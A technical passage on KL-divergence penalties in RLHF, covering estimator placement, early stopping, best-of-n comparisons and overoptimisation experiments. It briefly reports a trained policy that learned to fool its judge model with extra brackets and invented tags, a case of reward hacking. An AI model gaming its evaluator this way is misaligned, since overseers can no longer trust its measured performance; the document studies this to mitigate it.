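The penalty can enter either the reward or the training loss. PPO usually subtracts λ · k₁ from the reward model's score, where k₁ is the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and treats the result as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds a penalty to the loss and differentiates it, using k₃, an estimator that has a reputation for low noise. Although k₁ and k₃ are both unbiased estimates of KL divergence, the two methods aren't interchangeable, because training uses the gradient of the penalty rather than its value.

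Changing the policy's parameters changes the average of any estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often each response comes up:

gradient of (average k) = average of (gradient of k) + average of ( k · gradient of log π )

Adding k to the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and doesn't account for how changing the policy changes how often they are sampled. Subtracting k from the reward gives only the second term. For k₁, the first term is the average gradient of log π, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one, so the second term is the whole gradient. Using k₁ in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss adds only noise.

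The two-response policy shows what the other combinations do. A single parameter, the log-odds of A over B, controls the policy, which started at 0.5/0.5 and is now at 0.9/0.1. Each placement multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by some number, and the average of these products over responses is the push on the parameter. A positive push moves the policy back towards its starting point, and the correct push is 0.20.

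| Placement | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.20 |
| k₁ in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k₂ in the loss | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.20 |
| k₃ in the loss | 0.44 | −4.00 | 0.40 |
| k₃ in the reward | 0.14 | 2.39 | −0.20 |

Liu and colleagues proved that k₂ in the loss has the same average gradient as k₁ in the reward when the samples come from the current policy, even though k₂ is the only biased estimator of the three. Their proof treats a whole response as a single action. Code that squares the log ratio of each token separately misses the part of the gradient that comes from the effect of early tokens on how far later ones diverge.

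k₃ in the loss pushes the right way with the wrong strength. Its multiplier is 1 − π₀/π, which never exceeds 1 however much more probable a response has become, but grows without limit for responses the policy has nearly dropped. Averaged over the policy's responses, this is exactly the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the other direction. A trainer who adds k₃ to the loss thus gets a penalty that is severe on lost responses and mild on new ones, the reverse of what RLHF's usual direction provides. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty becomes weak late in training, when the policy has made its favourite responses far more probable than they were.

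k₃ in the reward is worse than no penalty. It is never negative, so it fines response B for having become rare, and fines it more than A. B then becomes rarer still.

Two sets of experiments on mathematics problems, with a checker supplying the reward, mostly support this. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with λ = 0.5. With k₁ in the loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty. With k₂ in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the initial one and the reward fluctuated less than with k₃ in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Training collapsed with k₃ in the reward but was stable with k₁ in the reward. It was also stable with k₃ in the loss, despite the wrong gradient. Unlike in the smaller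 experiment, k₁ in the loss made training unstable at two of the four coefficients for one model and three of the four for the other. Its gradient averages zero but can still disrupt training if it is noisy enough.

Shah and colleagues also found that the placement with a correct gradient produced better models, on held-out mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Putting k₁ in the reward is therefore a sensible default. It also helps when the samples are slightly out of date, because PPO's correction for old samples then covers the penalty. Liu and colleagues report that implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually leave that correction out.

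The meaning of a published coefficient also depends on where the KL penalty is placed. Setting λ = 0.05 gives a different penalty with k₃ in the loss than with k₁ in the reward, and the slope interpretation applies only to the reward penalty.

### The penalty as part of the goal

In the identity for the penalised objective, only the term −λ · KL(π ‖ π*) depends on the policy, so training with the penalty is the same as making the policy resemble π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) base their argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* on this equivalence. Statisticians call this kind of fitting variational inference. Here π* is a posterior that is too complicated to sample directly, so we train the policy towards the closest distribution that a language model can represent.

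On this view, λ is part of the goal itself rather than a restraint on the policy, and it determines how much the reward counts as evidence. The reward model's scores are log-odds, so at λ = 1, if people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7, the odds of 73 to 27. At λ = 0.1 the factor is 2.7 to the tenth power, or 22,000, as though ten independent judgements had agreed. With InstructGPT's best coefficients, each judgement counts 50 to 100 times, and with Anthropic's it counts 1,000 times. Such weights are hard to defend as a statement of belief, which suggests that trainers who use such small coefficients are not really trying to reach π* and rely on the run ending first.

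Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the target policy from the method of reaching it. If a policy turns out badly, either the target was wrong or training failed to reach it, and the remedies differ. The target needn't come from a reward model. Suppose the only requirement is that a chatbot never swears. The natural target is the initial policy with all swearing responses removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. If 5% of the initial policy's responses contain swearing, the target's KL divergence from the initial policy is about 0.05 nats, and it doesn't depend on a penalty coefficient λ. One could train a policy to match this target, or keep the initial policy and discard any responses that contain swearing.

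They give two reasons for not calling any of this RL. First, the collapse that the penalty prevents would happen even with a perfect reward, so maximising reward alone is the wrong goal. Second, methods that minimise a divergence from a target without being equivalent to RL give comparable results. They conclude that the divergence is what makes RLHF work. They also argue that collapse is a loss even for summaries and translations, where one could object that only the single best output matters, because a full distribution allows a model to express uncertainty and a model's single most probable output is often poor.

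They admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters such as λ. It also doesn't explain why proxy reward is roughly linear in √KL, though the Gaussian calculation explains this for one family of targets.

### Does the target itself collapse?

Whether the penalty prevents collapse depends on what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps the optimal policy π* from becoming deterministic. Because exp(r/λ) is never zero, π* gives every response some probability if the initial policy does.

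*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to succeed. This is compatible with the target keeping a response's probability above zero, because that probability can still be far too small to matter. If one response scores 0.1 points higher than another, people are predicted to prefer it only 52.5% of the time. Yet at λ = 0.02 the target multiplies its odds against the other by e⁵, or about 148, and at λ = 0.001 by e¹⁰⁰. A reward model's errors are easily larger than 0.1 points, so at these coefficients the target concentrates on whichever good response happens to score highest because of those errors. Better training doesn't prevent this, because perfect optimisation would reach that target.

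If two responses have exactly the same reward, the target keeps them in the ratio they had under the initial policy, whatever the value of λ. The penalty can therefore preserve the initial policy's variety but not create more. For example, an answer that was nine times as common as an equally rewarded one stays nine times as common.

The remedy in the 2026 paper is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which boosts rare good outcomes. The gradient must treat this division as a fixed multiplier, because otherwise the probabilities cancel and the term does nothing. The policy then settles on probabilities proportional to reward, so outcomes worth 1 and 0.9 end up at 53% and 47%. A KL penalty only interpolates between these proportions and the initial policy.

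Giving each response a probability proportional to its score is attractive when there are a handful of possible outcomes, such as several correct answers to a puzzle. It looks risky for free text, where mediocre responses vastly outnumber good ones. Even if each mediocre response has only a small positive score, together they crowd out the good ones. The KL penalty would again have to keep the text readable.

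### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

A KL penalty is still the norm with learned reward models. Recipes for verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code, have largely dropped it. Liu and colleagues cite DAPO, a training method for such rewards that omits the penalty to improve performance. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 recipe drops it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He also shows a healthy run without the penalty, in which GRPO trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for about a million episodes. The reward climbed steadily while the KL rose and then fluctuated.

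The main reason for the difference is that a checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model. A strange-looking proof that reaches the right answer still has the right answer, so distance from the initial policy is a much weaker sign of trouble. (It can still be one, if the checker has gaps.)

The penalty also costs more here. For a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0, and an initial policy that passes with probability p, the optimal policy passes with probability

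p · exp(1/λ) / ( 1 − p + p · exp(1/λ) )

| Initial pass rate | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.9% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

A large λ holds the policy back most on the problems it could rarely solve before, which are the ones the trainer most wants it to learn. A λ of 0.05 can do more harm than the table suggests, because the table's figures assume a perfectly efficient policy. A real policy also changes its style and habits during training, and the resulting divergence adds up over long reasoning. At λ = 0.05, the reward for a correct answer offsets the penalty on at most 20 nats of divergence, which is an average of 0.002 nats per token over 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

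Some recipes for training with verifiable rewards keep a KL penalty. ProRL includes a k₂ penalty in its loss and periodically resets the reference model. Liu and colleagues take ProRL's success over long runs as evidence that the penalty prevents overfitting.

Setting the penalty is also difficult for agents that use tools over many turns. A group that includes Lambert developed TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. They found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on λ = 0. The instabilities were absent in tasks with fewer than five turns and increased beyond ten. Lambert attributes them to a growing mismatch between the policy being updated and the one that generated the samples. A penalty for leaving the initial policy doesn't address this mismatch directly, but it may still help indirectly, since Shah and colleagues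 found that a KL penalty can stabilise training on samples from an older copy of the policy.

Even with a learned reward, the KL penalty can be dropped if something else allows for the reward model's errors. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) assume that the scores for each prompt may be wrong by up to a certain total. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between its reward and that of the best policy under the same corrected scores. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward of some sampled responses, and KL is used only to measure drift, which helps set the allowance for error. Their method's gold reward on held-out prompts peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

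The two methods lead to different policies when the trainer completely distrusts the reward model. A KL penalty returns the policy to the initial one as λ grows. The policy that minimises regret instead approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses as the allowance for error grows, and nearly all of those responses are gibberish. Wang and colleagues avoid this by starting from a good model and using only responses sampled from it, so their method still depends on the initial policy even though the objective does not include it.

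## Testing whether the penalty does more than early stopping

A trainer who wants a policy 20 nats from the initial one can either choose a λ at which the run settles near 20 nats, or train without the penalty and keep the snapshot saved at 20 nats. If both policies have the same gold reward, the penalty does no more than early stopping. If the penalised policy has a higher gold reward, the penalty has also changed the direction in which the policy moved. Gao and colleagues found no difference in gold reward, but a 2026 experiment suggests there is one. The disagreement may come from differences in what else was limiting the policy's updates.

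### OpenAI's penalty experiment

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, repeating the run with several KL penalty coefficients. They then plotted proxy and gold reward against KL.

Policies at the same KL had about the same gold reward, whatever the penalty coefficient λ. With a larger λ, KL and gold reward both levelled off sooner. A penalised run therefore followed the same curve of gold reward against KL as an unpenalised one but stopped advancing partway along it, which is why the researchers compare the penalty to early stopping.

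At a given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones. Suppose that at 20 nats an unpenalised policy has a proxy reward of 2.5 and a penalised one has 2.8, while both have a gold reward of 1.8. The penalty would seem to help if judged by proxy reward, but it would only have increased the gap between proxy and gold reward from 0.7 to 1.0.

The wider gap matters to anyone who uses proxy reward to decide when to stop training. If gold reward peaks when an unpenalised run reaches a proxy reward of 2.5, a penalised run will reach 2.5 at a lower KL, before its gold reward peaks.

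Oddly, the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward. If the proxy were gold reward plus independent noise, a fixed share of any proxy gain would also appear in gold reward. Either the extra proxy reward came entirely from the reward model's errors, or gains and losses in gold reward happened to cancel. Neither has to happen in every run, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They mostly used default PPO settings, and their sweep covers one policy size and one reward-model size.

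### PPO limits each update even without a penalty

PPO's clipping still constrained the runs with λ = 0. PPO collects a batch of responses and usually makes several updates on it. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. With the common clipping range of 0.2, a token whose probability should rise stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio passes 1.2, and one whose probability should fall stops once the ratio drops below 0.8. The limit is soft because gradients from other tokens can still push the ratio further.

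Gao and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on the KL divergence from a recent policy to the current one. Because the recent policy changes with every batch, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it moves in total. For example, a response that starts with a probability of one in a million and gains 20% per batch approaches certainty after about 76 batches. Similarly, if each batch moves the policy 0.02 nats in the same direction, √KL is 100 times as large after 100 batches as after one, so KL is 10,000 times as large, or 200 nats.

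A slower run gives the trainer more chances to save a snapshot near the peak, and it may also pass through better policies. The researchers found that clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they say they don't know why. One possible reason is that clipping acts on each token separately. A penalty on the average KL allows a large jump on a few tokens if the reward is high enough, whereas clipping slows the jump so that later batches can correct it.

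Clipping does nothing if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because the current policy is then the one that produced the batch and every ratio is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed. Two papers can therefore both report runs with "no penalty" when clipping limited the updates in only one of them. The fraction of updates that PPO clips, which Gao and colleagues plotted, is worth logging because it shows whether clipping had any effect.

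### An ideal case in which the two are identical

The early-stopping account is exactly true for one kind of training, in which a tabular softmax policy is trained with natural policy gradient. A tabular softmax policy has a separate adjustable score for every response to every prompt and converts these scores into probabilities. Natural policy gradient follows the direction that raises reward fastest for a given change in the policy, measured by KL divergence, whereas an ordinary gradient step measures the change in the parameters.

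For such a policy the natural gradient update has a simple form, which *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) gives for general decision problems. If a whole response counts as one action, it becomes

πₖ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₖ(y | x) · exp( η · r(x, y) )

where η is the step size. Each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. After m steps the multipliers have combined into exp(mηr). Writing t = mη for the total training time gives

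πₜ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( t · r(x, y) )

This is the closed-form optimum for a KL penalty with λ = 1/t. An unpenalised run stopped at time t therefore produces the same policy as a run trained to convergence with that penalty. The two policies have the same gold reward, however inaccurate the reward model is.

The two-response example is consistent with this. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a starting policy of 0.5/0.5, the unpenalised policy reaches 0.9/0.1 at t = 2.2. The optimum under the penalty is also 0.9/0.1 when λ = 1/2.2 ≈ 0.455.

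Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the equivalence for continuous training, where the steps are infinitely small. Their theorem also covers sequences of decisions, with the KL divergence at each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. For single responses the proof takes a few lines. Along the natural gradient, the log-probability of each response changes at the rate

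d/dt log πₜ(y | x) = r(x, y) − (average reward under πₜ)

Integrating from 0 to t gives t · r(x, y) minus a quantity that is the same for every response and only normalizes the probabilities.

The theorem also implies that, as t grows, the unpenalised policy approaches the highest-reward policy closest to the initial one. Any responses that tie for the top score keep their initial proportions, as they do when λ shrinks towards zero. So even without a penalty, the result of ideal training depends partly on the initial policy.

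The same calculation works for a penalised run that has not yet converged. Adding the penalty changes the rate above to r − λ · log(πₜ/π₀) minus a common term, and the solution is

πₜ ∝ π₀ · exp( s · r ), with s = (1 − exp(−λt)) / λ

A penalised run therefore passes through the same policies in the same order as an unpenalised one, but more slowly, and comes to rest at s = 1/λ. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, KL is s²/2:

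| Training time | KL without a penalty (nats) | KL with λ = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 200 | 37 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 49 |

The middle column grows with the square of training time, as KL approximately did in OpenAI's runs without a penalty. The right-hand column levels off, as KL did in OpenAI's runs with larger penalties.

### Why real runs differ

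In the ideal case, proxy reward also depends only on KL, because penalised and unpenalised runs both stay on the optimal frontier, where no policy can have a higher proxy reward at the same KL. OpenAI's penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than its unpenalised runs at the same KL, so its PPO runs can't all have been on that frontier.

One cause is that trainers use ordinary gradients (usually rescaled by an optimiser), which favour responses that are already common. The next table compares two unpenalised runs with three responses, where A and C deserve a reward of 1 and B deserves 0. Each run is stopped when B's probability has fallen to 10%.

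| Policy | A | B | C | Proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Natural gradient | 81% | 10% | 9% | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary gradient | 86.5% | 10% | 3.5% | 0.9 | 0.39 |

The natural gradient keeps A nine times as common as C. The ordinary gradient makes A about 25 times as common, because A's higher probability makes its score rise proportionally faster than C's. C becomes rarer than it was at the start even though it receives the top reward. The extra shift toward A increases the KL divergence without increasing the reward.

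A penalised run with λ = 0.455 ends at the middle row even with ordinary gradients, because its optimum doesn't depend on the path training takes. It reaches the same proxy reward with less KL than the stopped run, as OpenAI's penalised runs did. In this example the penalty could also improve gold reward. If C is the best answer, the penalised policy gives it 9% probability and the stopped policy gives it 3.5%. If A is the best answer, the stopped policy earns more gold reward.

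Two-response examples can't reveal this kind of difference, because every policy between the start and the optimum lies on the same path.

A language model also differs from the tabular case because its responses share parameters, so an update meant for one prompt changes the answers to others. In the tabular case, every prompt has the same training time t and the same λ. In a real run, the policy changes much faster on some prompts than on others. A penalty can pull the policy back on prompts where it has changed too far while letting it continue to change on the rest, but stopping ends training on all of them at once.

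Real runs also differ from the ideal update because they rely on samples. The ideal update raises the probability of a good response even if the policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it, but a real run will almost never draw that response. The samples it does draw give a noisy gradient, which moves the policy in directions unrelated to reward, and a penalty opposes that drift.

A penalised run may keep training after its KL has settled. A real policy can then keep changing in ways that raise proxy reward at the same KL, whereas an ideal one would stop changing. The resulting policy may rely more heavily on the reward model's errors. This could explain the wider gap between proxy and gold reward in OpenAI's experiments, although nobody seems to have tested it.

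These departures don't all favour the penalty. It could raise or lower gold reward at a given KL, or make no difference, and only experiments can determine which.

### Sweeps that compare the end of each run

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated OpenAI's design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy by PPO for 3,000 steps, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels before training the proxies on them, because human labellers often disagree.

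With a single 44-million-parameter proxy and these noisy labels, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty of λ = 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. The researchers then trained five copies of the proxy with different random seeds and combined their scores conservatively, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Without a penalty, both methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of λ = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward.

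In the noisy-label runs with a single proxy, a coefficient of 0.01 gave the best final gold reward, even though preventing a decline in gold reward took a coefficient of 0.2. This makes sense if the penalty slows optimization, because a policy that stops well short of the peak can end with less gold reward than one that goes somewhat past it. If gold reward never declines during a run, the policy may have stopped too soon.

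The ensemble results show that a KL penalty is useful whether or not it improves the frontier, because the trainer doesn't have to find the right moment to stop. When Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps with λ = 0.01 and a cautious ensemble, performance stayed stable.

Still, the final scores compare runs after equal numbers of steps, not at equal KL, and the penalty curves come from one PPO seed per reward model. The KL axis is also hard to use for fine comparisons because the researchers estimated KL with k₂, half the squared log ratio. Applied as written to whole responses, their formula turns a log ratio of about 17 into 150, the value at which they cut off most plots. The estimate also depends on the spread of the log ratios. If two policies both have a KL of 10 nats but their log ratios have standard deviations of 2 and 8, k₂ gives 52 and 82.

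Other comparisons of this kind are consistent with the early-stopping account but do not test it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO lowered proxy reward and improved the win rate. (Reward hacking is the policy's exploitation of errors in its reward.) Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. Both results would be expected if the runs with λ = 0.01 had gone past their peak, because anything that slowed them down would then help. The InstructGPT sweep, in which human ratings were better at 0.01 than at 0, is ambiguous in the same way.

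*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared the penalty with early stopping, using a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop an unpenalised run of Llama 2 7B. On two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty on the same standard reward model. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restricted the policy too much. This is evidence that good stopping can match or beat a penalty, but its strength depends on how well the penalty was tuned, because a λ that makes the run settle well short of the peak would produce the same result.

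Proxy reward can't settle the question either. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* varied λ and found that its new algorithm and PPO reached very similar proxy rewards at each KL. Even if one had reached a clearly higher proxy reward at the same KL, its gold reward might not have been higher, as OpenAI's experiment shows.

### A comparison of the best snapshots

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the early-stopping account. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on general instructions, using a variant of GRPO and reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the trained models' responses against reference responses, so the win rate serves as the gold reward. They applied early stopping based on the win rate during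 training to every run, with and without a penalty.

| Policy | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL without a penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points. The researchers did not match the runs by KL, but the comparison is still informative. If gold reward depended only on KL, the best snapshot of an unpenalised run would be at least as good as any penalised policy, because the run's KL starts at zero and rises, taking it through every level of gold reward that a penalised run could reach. The best unpenalised snapshot was instead worse at all three sizes.

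Missing the peak could produce the same table, but only if evaluations were infrequent. Suppose KL grows with the square of the number of steps and reaches 500 nats after 500 steps. Evaluating every 50 steps would measure the policy at 5, 20 and 45 nats, and the gold curve is flat enough that one of these measurements would be close to the peak in most cases.

The search over coefficients also favours the penalty, because the best of several runs tends to beat a typical one by chance. The researchers tried five values of λ for the two smaller models and two for the largest. If otherwise identical runs differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five is on average 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of two is 1.1 points above it. This effect could account for about half the gap at the smallest size, but very little of the 8.6-point gap at the largest. The 1.5-billion-parameter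 result also covers three repetitions of the whole pipeline, each with a new initial policy and reward model.

So in this setting the penalty probably did change the policy's direction. The most likely reason for the disagreement with OpenAI is that Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, so PPO-style clipping never took effect. They capped the overall size of each gradient, but that doesn't restrain individual tokens. If clipping and a KL penalty both suppress harmful jumps, the penalty has more effect when clipping is absent. They also put the penalty in the loss, whereas OpenAI put it in the reward. With GRPO's usual estimator, k₃, a penalty in the loss mainly discourages the policy from losing the initial policy's responses, so the two experiments may not have tested the same penalty.

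The same paper reports a larger effect that is weaker evidence on whether the penalty does more than early stopping. It trained policies on school mathematics problems, and a small language model that could see the correct answer judged their solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5% of the test problems before training, 55.5% after training with a penalty, and 1.9% after training without one. In a similar run with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, true accuracy peaked early, and the policy then learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. Stopping such a run in time would also improve its final accuracy, so final accuracies alone can't show whether the penalty does more than that. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

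On a summarisation task, the researchers plotted gold reward against KL for a range of fixed penalty coefficients λ. A method that periodically moves the reference policy outperformed all of these coefficients, although in theory it has the same optimum as a smaller fixed λ. Unless the researchers missed the right λ, the path the policy took during training again mattered, as well as how far it ended up from the initial policy.

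### How to run the test

A trainer can determine whether the penalty does more than early stopping in a particular setup by using a gold reward model and a few dozen runs on a small policy. The design below assumes that gold reward peaked in an earlier run at a KL divergence of about 20 nats from the initial policy.

1. Choose λ = 0 and four penalties that should settle on both sides of the peak. If rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the ideal values for 10, 20, 40 and 80 nats are 0.22, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.08. Real runs will settle at a lower KL, so a short trial may suggest smaller values.
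2. Train with five seeds for each λ. Give each seed its own reward model, trained on the same comparisons in a different order, and use that reward model for every λ. Put k₁ in the reward, where its gradient is correct, and keep all other settings the same.
3. Save snapshots at even steps of √KL, for example every 0.5. Keep training the penalised runs for a while after their KL has levelled off, and save snapshots there too.
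4. Draw fresh samples from every snapshot on the same held-out prompts. Estimate KL with k₁ or the exact next-token calculation, and score the samples with the gold model.
5. Plot gold reward against √KL for each run. At several fixed values of KL, interpolate between snapshots and subtract the unpenalised gold reward from the penalised one, seed by seed.
6. Repeat the λ = 0 runs and one penalised set with a single update per batch, so that clipping has no effect.

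Five seeds are enough to find a difference of useful size. Suppose gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, each snapshot answers 1,000 prompts, and identical runs differ by a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the difference between two coefficients is then

√( 2 · (0.05² + 0.032²) / 5 ) = 0.037

so the test can detect a difference of about 0.075, or 4% of the 1.79 points at the peak in the earlier illustrative curve. With one seed the threshold would be about 0.17, or 9%, and a real improvement could easily pass for noise.

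If the penalty only acts as early stopping, penalised and unpenalised policies should have the same gold reward at equal KL, both while the penalised policy's KL is still changing and after it has settled. A consistent difference larger than two standard errors would refute this. If penalised policies have more gold reward, the penalty improves the frontier and is worth keeping. If they have less, it is better to train without the penalty and stop early. If the difference appears only after KL has settled, the penalised run should also be stopped at that point.

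A second test compares the best snapshots from penalised and unpenalised runs, provided the trainer selects them on one set of prompts and scores them on another. If the penalised snapshot earns higher gold reward, that refutes the claim that the penalty only acts as early stopping. A lower score doesn't refute it, because a penalised run may settle before it reaches peak gold reward. Higher proxy reward at equal KL, or higher gold reward after the same number of steps, is compatible with the claim.

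A null result supports the claim that the penalty does no more than early stopping only if the trainer decides beforehand what difference is too small to matter. If the penalty has no effect on gold reward with clipping but raises it without clipping, the OpenAI result and the 2026 result are both right, and the penalty substitutes for PPO's own limit on policy updates.

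## Comparing training methods at equal KL

KL can be used to compare penalised and unpenalised runs of the same algorithm. In principle it could also be used to compare different training methods, because PPO, best-of-n sampling and supervised fine-tuning all produce policies with a measurable KL divergence from the initial one. Gao and colleagues plotted RL and best-of-n against √KL and concluded that KL is a poor measure of how much optimisation each has done.

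### RL against best-of-n sampling

Without a KL penalty, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward. Its gold reward also peaked and began to fall at a much higher KL.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the difference in KL to where each method starts its search. Best-of-n always draws from the initial policy and so searches close to it, while each RL step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats, whereas doubling the number of RL steps roughly quadruples the KL. To get from 10 nats to 40, an RL run has to train for about twice as long, but best-of-n would need about 10¹³ times as many draws.

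Stopping an RL run at the KL where gold reward peaks under best-of-n would end it much too early. Best-of-n therefore can't be used to choose the stopping point for RL, even though it needs no training and so makes its own peak easy to find for a new reward model.

The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, which both directly optimise. Early on, RL still needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward, so it produced the better policy despite being less KL-efficient. KL also doesn't measure compute, which best-of-n uses to generate n responses to each question and RL uses during training.

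Proxy reward is also limited as an axis because it is only comparable between runs that use the same reward model. Even then, the relation between proxy and gold reward can change, as it did when OpenAI added a KL penalty.

### Two objections to KL as a common measure

Gao and colleagues first object that a policy can change in ways that add KL without adding proxy or gold reward. Suppose a policy learns to open every response with "Certainly", which the initial policy did 1% of the time and which doesn't affect the reward model's score. That change alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL. Changes too small to notice also add up, since random drift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 200 tokens.

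A well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. If the initial policy agrees to some kind of request half the time, a policy that always agrees, and otherwise writes as before, is only 0.69 nats away. A policy at 5 nats may therefore have changed more in the ways people care about than another at 50.

### Why theory seems to disagree

In theory, RL should be more efficient than best-of-n. For a given KL budget, its target is the optimal policy π* at the λ that uses up the budget. If RL reached that policy, best-of-n could at most match its reward.

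Best-of-n comes close to this optimum. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, it achieved more than 90% of the highest possible gain at its KL. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares best-of-n with the optimal policy by win rate, the probability that a response beats one from the initial policy according to the reward being optimised. Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, or 67% at n = 2. The optimal policy at the same KL wins less than one percentage point more often, and the difference is smaller for larger n. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-n close to the optimal curve in two worked examples.

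*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the best-of-n policy and the optimal policy with the same KL budget become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the text is generated. In its simulations with randomly generated distributions, the KL divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 for n up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible responses. With fewer than ten possible responses, it stayed below 0.5. In real text, each token depends on the ones before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence holds in a simple model of such dependence, a Markov chain. It defines equivalence per token, meaning that the divergence divided by the length of the text goes to zero, so the total divergence could still grow.

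Mroueh offers a bound for finite n. If the reward always lies between −M and M, the budget is Δ nats and n = exp(Δ), then

KL(best-of-n ‖ optimum) ≤ √(2π) · (M/λ) · ( exp(2M/λ) − 1 ) · exp(−Δ/2)

The last factor shrinks as the budget grows, but the factor exp(2M/λ) more than offsets this because λ also depends on the budget. A reward in this range can move the optimal policy at most 2M/λ nats, so 2M/λ must be at least Δ. At a budget of 5 nats, the bound is at least 76 nats, which is too loose to show that the policies are close. The simulations and the Gaussian calculation are better evidence.

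So the constraint itself doesn't make RL inefficient, and the waste must come from the path PPO takes. One can see where the extra KL goes by splitting it in two. For a single prompt, this is an identity:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = (KL between the two policies' distributions of proxy reward) + (average KL between the two policies among responses with equal proxy reward)

The first term is the least KL that could produce the trained policy's scores. The second term is zero for the optimal policy and for best-of-n, which selects only by score and so keeps equally scored responses in their original proportions. It is not guaranteed to be zero for PPO, because noisy gradients, a bias towards responses that are already common, and parameters shared between prompts all shift probability among responses with the same score.

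Suppose a PPO policy is 50 nats from the initial one, and its average proxy reward has risen by four standard deviations, with the scores still Gaussian and their spread unchanged. The KL between the initial and new reward distributions is then 4²/2 = 8 nats, and the other 42 nats come from changes that don't affect the proxy reward. Best-of-n would reach the same proxy reward at about 9 nats, with n around 20,000. The slope of reward against √KL is proportional to the correlation between the policy's change and the reward, so the KL needed for a given gain is inversely proportional to the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.5 requires four times as much KL as a correlation of 1, and the 0.4 in this example requires more than six times as much.

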